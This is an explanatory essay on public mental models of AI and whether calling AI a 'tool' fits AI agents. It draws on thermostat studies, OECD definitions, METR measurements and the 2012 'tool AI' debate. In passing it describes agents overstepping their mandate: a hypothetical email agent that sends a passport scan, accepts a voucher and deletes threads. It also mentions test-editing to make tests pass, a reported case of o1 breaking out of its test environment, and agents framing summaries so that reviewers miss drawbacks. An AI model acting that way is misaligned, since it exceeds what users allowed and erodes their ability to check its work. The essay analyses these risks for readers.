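# Is AI a tool? How the public pictures AI, and whether that picture fits AI agents

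## Mental models and how researchers study them

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, an instrument with no goals or understanding of its own. A growing number of AI systems are agents, which receive a goal and then choose and carry out the steps themselves. Whether calling AI a tool prepares people for agents depends partly on what they expect when they use one. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such expectations since at least the early 1980s, mostly for much simpler machines.

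Suppose someone who has learned that AI is a tool connects an agent to her email account and asks it to get her a refund for a cancelled flight. If she pictures something like a word processor, she will expect a draft and check its wording. But the agent might also search years of old mail for the booking, send a passport scan to an address it found there, accept a voucher on her behalf and delete the thread once the matter looks closed. Checking a draft would reveal none of this. To catch or prevent it, she would have to look in the sent folder or limit what the agent can do before it starts, and she will do neither unless it occurs to her that the agent could take such steps.

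### What a mental model is

A person's working picture of a system is a mental model. *Mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2011) describes mental models as internal representations of the world that people build from their own experience and use to reason and make decisions. A person can use a mental model to simulate what would happen, which a stock of facts alone doesn't allow. For example, *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) notes that most people know at once that they could throw a potato further than a potato chip, even if they have never thrown either. For software, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Academies report, defines the model as knowledge that lets users try out an action mentally before they take it.

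In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the psychologist Donald Norman distinguishes four things. The first is the target system, *t*, which here is the email agent. The second is the conceptual model, *C(t)*, which engineers and teachers construct and which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The third is the user's mental model, *M(t)*, which develops through use and only has to work. The fourth is the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. A lesson on how AI works gives pupils a conceptual model, but the mental model they use at the keyboard may be rather different.

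Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices, and found their mental models incomplete, unstable and full of superstition. Experienced calculator users pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. He thought this was sensible in a way, because following one rule that works on every calculator takes less thought than remembering what each one needs. He also noticed that mental models lack firm boundaries, so people mix up the features of similar devices. That could matter a good deal for AI, because a chatbot that only answers and an agent that sends email can be used through the same text box.

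Folk theories and framings are related to mental models but distinct from them. A folk theory is an informal explanation that people build from experience and hearsay. The anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, adds that a social group shares it and that it is abstract enough to cover many similar situations. Gentner considers folk theories larger in scale than mental models, though she grants that the terms overlap. "Apps listen to conversations to choose adverts" is a folk theory, while an expectation about what a particular assistant will do with a particular request is part of a mental model. A framing is a description offered to people, such as "AI is a tool" on a classroom poster, that makes one mental model more likely than another without guaranteeing it.

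An attitude is an evaluation, such as liking, fear or trust. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) point out in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* that mental models can help explain attitudes. But the same attitude can rest on quite different models. For example, two people may both distrust an email agent, one because she expects it to crash halfway and the other because he expects it to go further than he asked. She would check whether it had finished the task, while he would check whether it had done anything he didn't ask for.

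### A wrong model that works

Kempton studied the household thermostat. In most of the homes he had in mind, it is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room falls below the chosen temperature and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed. Kempton called this the feedback theory. Many people instead hold what he called the valve theory, that the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, and the further they turn it, the more heat comes out. They therefore set it high to warm a cold house faster, although the furnace produces heat at the same rate either way.

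Kempton estimated from his own interviews and two small studies by others that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The estimate is rough because he interviewed only 12 people in detail, of whom two gave the full theory and at least three gave part of it. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also describes distinct and inaccurate models of home heating.

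The valve theory survives because much of the advice that follows from it is good. People who hold it turn the heat up in colder weather, which is right in many houses because draughts chill the outlying rooms. Setting the dial too high for a while also makes someone who comes in from the cold comfortable sooner, because their clothes and the walls are still cold when the air reaches the normal temperature. The theory correctly implies that lower settings burn less fuel, though the actual reason is that a warmer house loses more heat. One of Kempton's informants had a husband who held the more accurate feedback theory and wrongly concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saves nothing. The drawbacks of the valve theory are that people fiddle with the dial a lot and waste fuel when they forget to turn it back.

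Kempton's interviews also bear on AI, because a thermostat is about the simplest device that a person can give a goal and leave to do the switching. In the valve theory, it is an instrument whose output depends on how far a person turns it. A farmer who held the feedback theory talked about the heating almost as a creature that would "kick off" by itself once it got up to temperature, and others spoke of the thermostat feeling the cold. Kempton described their metaphor as a little person with a switch. The people who pictured the thermostat anthropomorphically were therefore right about the mechanism, unlike those who pictured it as an instrument. The same may not hold for AI agents, which do far more than flip one switch, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the more sober-sounding description is more accurate.

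A wrong mental model causes harm when people rely on it outside the situations where it happened to work. Gentner's example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators saw high pressure in the reactor's coolant water, concluded that there was too much water, and pumped large amounts out. In fact the level was dangerously low, and the pressure was high because the water was turning to steam. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 proposal for a 2027 conference workshop, give a small example from AI. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should ignore. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may unknowingly send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company.

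Knowing how a device works seems to help most when something goes wrong. Gentner cites a 1984 experiment by Kieras and Bovair in which people with a causal model of a simulated device operated it more accurately and diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who knew only the operating procedure.

### Agency, experience and anthropomorphism

When an AI system can write fluent email, part of a user's mental model of it concerns what sort of mind, if any, it has. Psychologists call this mind perception. Most later work builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which used 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character they liked more. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called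 Kismet.

A factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many ratings, reduced 18 capacities to two dimensions. Experience covered 11 of the capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency but low on experience, so the two don't always go together. Theriault and Young (2014) cite the robot as another example, since people may credit it with complex goals and still doubt that it feels pain or fear.

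Agency and experience also correlated with different moral judgments. Judgments of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. These correlations are based on just 13 characters, and the robot among them long predates today's chatbots. Later researchers have not agreed on the number of dimensions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts with one, two and three dimensions. The three-dimension account splits agency into thinking and planning.

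Still, the distinction helps clarify what a person means by calling AI "just a tool." She may mean that it feels nothing, that it plans nothing, or both. Only the belief about planning helps her much in deciding what to check in her mailbox.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human. People can credit a system with agency without anthropomorphizing it. Theriault and Young liken perceived agency to the target of the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A chess player can expect a chess program to go after her queen without thinking it human in any other way. Pauketat and colleagues also distinguish anthropomorphism from the automatic social responses that people show towards computers. A user may thank a chatbot automatically, so the thanks are weak evidence that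 the user thinks of it as a person.

### How researchers find out

Researchers usually start with interviews, which can reveal mental models they hadn't thought to ask about. The clearest valve theorist Kempton interviewed, a well-educated man he calls Bill, compared the thermostat to a gas pedal, an electric mixer and a tap, and drew consistent conclusions from the comparison. Yet Bill described himself as ignorant about such devices. If a questionnaire had asked him whether he understood thermostats, he would have answered no, and researchers would not have learned about his detailed theory.

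But people can also form a mental model because of the researcher's questions. While talking to Kempton, Bill worked out that his parents' furnace must regulate itself. Seven months later he said, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me", and thought he had probably gone back to his old habits. Some researchers let participants lead instead, by having them think aloud as they work or explain the system back to someone else. Both methods still rely on people describing their mental models, which Gentner warns they often cannot do fully.

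Drawing avoids some of these problems, and it suits children. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list a study in which people drew the surroundings of a voice assistant. A drawing can show which parts a person thinks a system has and where they think its data goes, but it is much worse at showing what they expect the system to do next. Someone who draws a metal robot may be showing what they believe, or may only be using the standard way to draw "AI".

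A similar doubt applies to metaphors, since people can use a figure of speech without reasoning from it. The best answer comes from research on electricity that Gentner describes. Some people picture current as water in a pipe, others as a crowd moving through a hall. The water model makes it easier to work out what extra batteries do, because a battery is like a pump, while the crowd model makes resistors easier, because a resistor is like a gate. When people filled in a questionnaire about their picture and then predicted how circuits would behave, those with the water model did better on batteries and those with the crowd model did better on resistors, so they were reasoning from the metaphors. Few collections of metaphors for AI will show whether people reason from them unless researchers add a prediction task of this kind.

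Surveys reach many more people but offer them ready-made answers. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, showed 345 people one of three product-search pages and asked what role the system played, letting them tick as many roles as they liked. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort participants into three groups. In the group they named "tool-heavy traditionalists", 79% had ticked "tool". In the "pragmatic assistants" group, 78% had ticked "tool", and all of them had also ticked "assistant", so "tool" on its own hardly distinguished the two groups. If a survey reports how many people call AI a tool but not what else they call it, readers can infer little about what those people expect from it.

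Researchers use vignette experiments to test whether a description changes what people think. Different groups read different short descriptions and then answer the same questions. In four such experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. This design can show cause and effect, which a plain survey cannot. But it is hard to change only one belief at a time, and describing the AI as sentient also made people see it as more autonomous. Participants also only read about a system and rated it, which is different from giving one access to their email.

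Observing what people do comes closest to revealing the model that guides their actions. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* compared the interviews with hourly thermostat records from houses in New Jersey. In one house, the setting changed mainly when people got up, went out or went to bed. In another, somebody adjusted it at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, as a valve theorist would. But Kempton had not interviewed these families, and he conceded that the second household might have been arguing about the temperature. Bill's behavior, by contrast, did not always reflect his model. He believed that a high setting would heat the house faster but thought using one was sinful, so he sometimes set the dial as a feedback theorist would. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for games as a compromise, because records of play provide evidence about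 players' models beyond what they consciously report.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers using these methods can't assume that a person has a single mental model. Gentner describes novices who give conflicting explanations for why a towel dries and why a puddle dries, without noticing the conflict. The National Academies report suggests that people may use one representation for routine work and another when they have to recover from an error. Pauketat and colleagues say that a general model of "AI" and a specific model of a system such as ChatGPT can be active at the same time. Someone may sincerely say in a survey that AI is a tool and an hour later give an agent unsupervised access to her inbox, as she would a trusted assistant.

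Researchers have not agreed on how to study people's mental models of AI. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed 88 studies and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some of the studies covered a particular system and others covered AI in general, so their results may not be about the same thing. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues add that the field often uses "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably, and they expect agents to make this research harder. Agents are opaque, they adapt, and they act across a user's files, applications and web accounts, so a mental model has to cover more, and the user sees less of what it covers. In their workshop plan, participants elicit each other's mental models of a system such as a coding agent, using whichever method they prefer.

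The most informative questions to ask the woman with the refund would be ones that people with a tool model would answer differently from people with an agent model, such as what will happen if the airline offers a voucher while she is asleep. Researchers would learn more from her prediction than from the noun she uses for the AI, and still more from which folders she opens the next morning.

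## What makes something a tool or an agent

The woman waiting for her refund could call her email agent a tool and be right in one sense but badly wrong in another. The simplest way to tell tools from agents is by whether the user chooses the steps, as with a tool, or the system chooses its own, as with an agent. An agent is also goal-directed, meaning that it changes its steps when circumstances change.

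The psychologist William James illustrated this in 1890. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet will press against a card placed in the way and stay there, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or goes round. Likewise, if the airline's refund address no longer works, an email template is useless until somebody edits it, while an email agent may look for another address.

### Competing definitions

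*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026, defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. A companion OECD post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, explains that "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it for a long time with little supervision. One program that tries to get a refund is an AI agent. If one agent searched the mail, another wrote to the airline and a third watched the bank account, that would be agentic AI. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes agentic AI as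 breaking down tasks, selecting tools and assessing intermediate results, all of which a single agent can do.

The OECD also distinguishes autonomy from agency, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement. Agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. The email agent falls somewhere in between, because it sets intermediate goals, such as finding the booking reference, but the woman chose the final goal of getting a refund. So a system can meet the OECD's definition of an AI agent without having everything the OECD includes in agency.

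Philosophers have mostly discussed tools and agency separately. On a common account, an artifact is an object intentionally made for a purpose. Every AI agent fits that description, so something can be both an artifact and an agent. Aristotle had a category, the living tool, for things that are both tools and agents. In the *Politics*, he calls the rudder the helmsman's lifeless tool and the lookout his living one. He also counted slaves as living tools, which shows that calling someone or something a tool can describe an imposed role and leave out nearly everything else about them.

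The standard philosophical account of agency, which descends from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is stricter than the OECD's definition. To act is to do something intentionally and for a reason, and in Davidson's version a reason consists of a belief and a desire. If language models have neither, they are not agents in this sense, even when they carry out tasks such as sending emails. The legal definition also excludes them. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), which compares definitions, describes a legal agent as a person who acts on behalf of a principal and in the principal's best interests. The paper's own definition, written with businesses in mind, is that agentic AI is "a service delivery mechanism for multi-step AI tools", which makes it hard to contrast agents with tools.

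The OECD's definition of an AI agent is the most useful of these for someone deciding what to check in her mailbox, because she can apply it by watching what the system does.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, known as a scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages a loop. "Tool" here has a narrower meaning, a function that the model can call, such as a mail search. With the refund, the loop might go like this:

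1. **Goal.** The woman types that she wants a refund for her cancelled flight. The scaffold passes this to the model, along with a list of the functions it can call.
2. **Planning.** The model writes out some steps, such as finding the booking, reading the airline's policy and sending a claim.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a line in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, for example a mail search for the airline's name. The scaffold recognizes the format and runs the search.
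4. **Observation.** The scaffold adds the search results to the text that the model has in front of it.
5. **Repetition.** The model reads all of this and writes its next call, which may depart from the plan. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or cost.

The woman wrote one sentence, and the later steps depended on the model, the search results and rules in the scaffold. Developers train models to work well in such loops, but the same model can also be used in a chatbot. A chatbot shows the model's text on a screen, whereas an agent sends some of it to a program that carries it out.

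The scaffold can also pause to get a human's approval. PPC Land lists four levels of "action autonomy" from the OECD paper. At the lowest level, the system makes recommendations and a human decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and proceeds only if a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involved. The woman may move her email agent up a level or two by ticking a box marked "always allow", so whether she has a tool or an agent can depend on her settings as well as the product.

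Agents can now do a lot of work in this loop. The evaluation group METR rates them by the length of task they can finish with a 50% chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a figure of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the capabilities of public models were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

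METR calls this figure a time horizon. Its researchers first estimate how long each task takes human experts, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. They then fit a curve showing how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer, and find the task length at which the rate crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third.

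The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier work, which would include getting money out of an airline. The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

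### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that AI is a tool may be making a claim about behavior (it does only what its user makes it do), responsibility (people answer for what it does), or mind (it has no understanding or feelings). People often make all three claims together, as though each supported the others, but one can easily be true when another is false.

A soldier who follows an unlawful order to the letter does only what his commander makes him do, so the behavior claim is true of him. The other two claims are false, because he has a mind and a court may convict him. A stock-trading program can place orders that nobody at the firm wanted, which makes the behavior claim false of it, but the other two are true because it feels nothing and the firm must cover the losses. A limited company has no feelings of its own, yet a court can fine it. The table applies the claims to some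 harder cases.

| | Does only what its user makes it do | People answer for what it does | Has no understanding or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washing machine | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Satnav | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Guide dog | No | Yes | No |
| Autopilot | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Coding agent | No | Yes, but people dispute who | Disputed |

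A washing machine runs for an hour unattended, and some models adjust the water to the load. But its designers fixed the possible steps in advance, and the user picks among them. A satnav looks goal-directed because it works out a route the driver may never have thought of and changes it when there is a traffic jam, but it can't turn the wheel. An autopilot can move the controls and constantly corrects for wind, but it holds a course and altitude that the pilots set, using a small range of movements that engineers understand well.

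Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command to step into traffic, so a good guide dog is useful partly because it doesn't only do what its user makes it do. It also has feelings. Yet if it knocks over a cyclist, any lawsuit would be against a person, not the dog. Knowing that humans are responsible for an AI agent's actions therefore doesn't help a person predict whether the agent will do what they expect.

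A chatbot writes sentences that its user did not choose, but they have little effect until somebody acts on them. Companies still answer for what their chatbots write. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice that its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A coding agent can also edit files, install software and run programs. If it deletes a customer database, the user, the user's employer and the developer may each blame the others. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame people for behavior they could neither predict nor control. Courts can close the gap by making somebody liable regardless of fault, as they often do for animals, but that person is then responsible because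 people decided to assign responsibility that way.

The responsibility column has almost the same entry in every row, from the hammer to the coding agent, so although the principle is sound, it is a poor guide to how a particular system behaves. The mind column doesn't help much either, because the autopilot and the hammer have the same entry.

### Talking about goals without asserting a mind

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to say that a coding agent has a goal without first settling whether it understands anything. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics, as when they predict that a dropped phone will fall. From the design stance, they assume that a thing will work as its designers intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, they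 treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and goals it ought to have, and predict that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass. She can't use the physical stance to predict what it will do, because nobody can calculate billions of numerical operations by hand. From the design stance, she can predict little more than that it will write some code. From the intentional stance, she can predict that if the agent fails to repair the program, it may try something else that makes the test pass, including editing the test. This prediction is useful, and it doesn't require her to suppose that the agent cares about tests.

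The usual objection is that this would give goals to far too many things. Dennett raised it himself with the example of a lectern. Someone could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the right place, and staying put would then count as rational. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky made a similar point about Google Maps in 2012, when he noted that someone could fit any set of actions with a utility function, a numerical score for how much an agent wants each outcome.

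Dennett replied that attributing goals to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, since people could already tell that it would stay put. The intentional stance is worth using when it helps people predict things that they couldn't with the simpler stances, especially how a system will get round an obstacle. By that standard, a lectern fails, a thermostat is borderline and a coding agent passes fairly easily. A satnav is close to the thermostat, because "it will recalculate the fastest route" is as useful for prediction as "it wants to get me there".

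I think this reply works against the lectern, but it leaves two difficulties.

The same behavior can fit several goals. An email agent that accepts a voucher may be trying to get the woman her money or only to close the case, and she might not find out which until the two goals conflict. The other difficulty is Dennett's claim that a system whose behavior the stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs, in the only sense there is. Many philosophers reject this. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. But people can use the stance to make predictions without accepting Dennett's theory.

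### Harari and Margaryan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done a lot to popularize the view that AI is an agent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview, he says, "You invent an atom bomb, you decide which cities to bomb." By contrast, he argues, AI starts to make such decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary on it.

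These are claims about behavior. Harari says that AI thinks, in a way alien to humans, but his argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings. He has separated intelligence from consciousness since *Homo Deus*. He exaggerates how new it is for machines to make decisions. Autopilots and trading programs did so long before chatbots, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because its software placed orders by mistake. He also moves quickly from what AI could decide to what it does decide. An AI system chooses which cities to bomb only if somebody connects it to the bombers, and that person is responsible for doing so.

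In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, replies to a later version of Harari's claim. She contrasts framings of AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and defends the tool framing. She defines agency as acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and says machines currently have none of these. Her list closely follows the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency.

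Some items on that list partly concern behavior. An email agent writes a plan before it acts, which resembles forethought, and changes course when a step fails, which resembles self-reactiveness. Margaryan could answer that the resemblance is superficial and that real forethought requires a person who means something by it. That position is reasonable, but it makes her claim about the mind, and Harari's examples don't contradict it.

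Her other main claim is that AI should remain firmly under human control and serve human purposes. This is a demand about how people build and govern AI, and it is closely tied to responsibility. She cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who says that when people seem to hand agency to machines, they are handing it to whoever designs and controls those machines. The demand would have little point if AI, like a hammer, could do only what its users made it do.

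Harari can therefore be right about what AI systems do while Margaryan is right about what they lack and who should answer for them. The two still disagree about which word to use with the public. Harari worries that "tool" will make people complacent, while Margaryan worries that "agent" will make them give up authority that belongs to them. That disagreement depends on how people react to the words, so definitions can't settle it.

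### The "tool AI" debate

People who worried about advanced AI had also argued over the words "tool" and "agent" more than a decade earlier, but they were asking a different question. They wanted to know whether developers could make a very capable AI safe by building it as a tool.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute, which studied the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He argued it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

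Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of *A* and some alternatives, while the agent executes *A*. Programmers can choose the tool version of any system in which they can separate the calculation from what follows, and Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software. He expected a general AI in tool mode to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, since it would have no reason to mislead anyone.

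Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute, acknowledged that it had not yet addressed the idea in clear writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, then addressed it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he treated Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle", a system that answers questions by producing plans. *Tools want to become agents*, another post from the discussion, points out that when somebody asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the AI itself is one of the most effective resources, so the best plan may well be to let it pursue the goal.

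The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against relying on tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Gwern argues partly from economics. If a human has to approve each action, the human soon becomes the slowest part of the process. When human review takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1/*h*. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can never trade more than twice as fast, while its competitors can remove staff from the process. Human review may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

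The essay's more ambitious argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that can only use what it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent that takes no action except to communicate is a tool, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes, as Gwern concedes, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, which is a large assumption when a mistake could do serious harm.

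Events since then have partly supported each of them. Karnofsky expected general AI to arrive in a form that people could run as a tool, and the first widely used language models did. They learned most of what they knew by predicting existing text, without acting, which counts against the strongest version of Gwern's argument about intelligence. Today's agents also still offer the choice between displaying an action and executing it, through their approval settings.

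But people soon moved beyond the tool version, largely for the reasons Gwern gave. About half of the developers in a Stack Overflow survey cited by the OECD paper were using AI agents at work or planned to, though 38% had no such plans. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the labs' efforts to build agents to business sense and user demand. It also mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of AI as a tool like a screwdriver. The pressure to build agents is weaker for some products, such as pocket calculators, which would be worse if they acted on their own initiative.

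The agent loop also fits poorly with Karnofsky's two-step program, which treats the data as fixed. An email agent can't work out the best way to get a refund before it acts, because to find out what is possible it has to search the mailbox and perhaps write to the airline, which is itself an action. Karnofsky anticipated something like this, suggesting that a tool could recommend collecting more data and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that they worked as intended.

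Even when people still review what the system proposes, they see only what it shows them. Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to humans or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. If the woman's agent asks her to approve "accept the airline's offer" and she taps yes without learning that the offer is a voucher, she loses her refund even though she used the agent exactly as one would use Karnofsky's tool.

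## How adults picture algorithms, assistants and chatbots

Software was making choices for people long before they could give an AI agent access to their email, and many of them didn't know it. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than 60% did not know an algorithm decided which of their friends' posts appeared in their news feeds. The sample was small and the finding is now largely out of date, but what the users believed instead is still instructive.

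The researchers showed each user two feeds, one with everything their friends had posted and one with only what Facebook had selected. Users were most upset when posts from close friends and relatives were missing from the second feed. Many had assumed that these people had chosen not to share things with them. Two to six months later, most users were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control.

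So the users who didn't know about the filter had no mental model of it, and they explained its effects by whatever they could see. Similarly, if the woman with the cancelled flight has an agent that archives the airline's replies, she may well decide that the airline is ignoring her.

People who do know about a feed algorithm have plenty of theories about it. In later work, Eslami and colleagues recorded theories that Facebook shows more posts from the friends a user interacts with, and that it promotes whatever is popular with everyone. Michael DeVito and colleagues (2017) analyzed 102,827 tweets from a protest against a rumoured change to Twitter's timeline. Some protesters described specifically how the new algorithm would rank tweets, while others described little more than a force that would ruin the site. Both groups had theories about a system they hadn't used yet, as many people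 probably do about AI agents.

### Voice assistants

A voice assistant is harder to overlook because it talks, but its users may still know little about what it can do or where their words go. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 people who used assistants such as Siri. The users expected much more than the assistants could do, had few ways to learn their limits, and often fell back on simple tasks.

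Nathan Malkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of smart speakers and found that almost half did not know that the companies kept their recordings permanently. People can also overestimate how much data a device collects. Yaxing Yao and colleagues had people draw how Bluetooth beacons work. Shops use these small transmitters to send messages to nearby phones. The most common misconception was that the beacons collected and stored information about users.

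Smit Desai and Michael Twidale (2022), as summarized in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor*, found that users described voice assistants like Alexa as a computer, a friend or even a child, and that the metaphors shifted with how the system behaved. The child metaphor is the most relevant to oversight, because people expect to have to keep an eye on a child.

### AI in general

"Artificial intelligence" is harder to define than Alexa. In 1991 the AI researcher Roger Schank distinguished four views of what makes a machine intelligent: making connections nobody anticipated, applying the rules of human experts, doing something no machine has done before, or learning. Three decades later, researchers updated his list with 50 interviews in German. They asked people how they would explain AI to a friend, and what they would expect of a door or a bank account with AI. The answers contained six ideas: that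 AI automates set tasks, acts independently, behaves like a human, simulates human abilities, surpasses humans, or teaches itself.

The first two ideas are close to the tool and agent pictures. One interviewee described AI as "a machine that takes over our routine tasks", and another said it "can make decisions independently". So some people pictured AI as an agent before ChatGPT existed. We can't tell from the interviews how many did, because the interviewees came from the interviewers' own social circles, were 28 on average and mostly had degrees.

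Definitions of AI also differ by setting. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national surveys in the United States, one about AI in the workplace and one about AI in everyday life. Workers emphasized efficiency and automation, while the general public linked AI to a wide range of everyday technologies. Because the surveys covered different groups, they don't show whether the same person defines AI differently at work and in everyday life.

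The largest collection of pictures is also American. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 people a month, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, for the best metaphor for how AI works. They removed answers that looked written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors. Using clustering software and then their own judgment, they found 20 common kinds. The table lists some of them.

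| AI is like a... | Share of metaphors | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Not significant |
| Brain | 10% | Not significant |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |

Tools, such as a calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife, were the most common metaphor, but only one person in ten chose one. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together make up about 32%. Assistants, robots, genies, children, teachers, friends, animals, gods, fairy-tale characters and thieves together make up about 33%. By this rough count, Americans were about as likely to compare AI to a being that does things as to an object that people use.

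The share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model, which estimated how likely a human pronoun was to fit in place of "AI" in each metaphor:

score = log [ *P*(he or she) / *P*(it) ]

A score above zero counted as anthropomorphic. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The method is consistent and works on thousands of answers, but it measures participants' wording more directly than their beliefs. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which could also be said of an encyclopedia.

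A similar method showed that the metaphors came to portray AI as 41% warmer, meaning friendlier and more trustworthy, but 8% less competent. The collection ends in August 2024, when few people had used an agent, so today's metaphors may be quite different.

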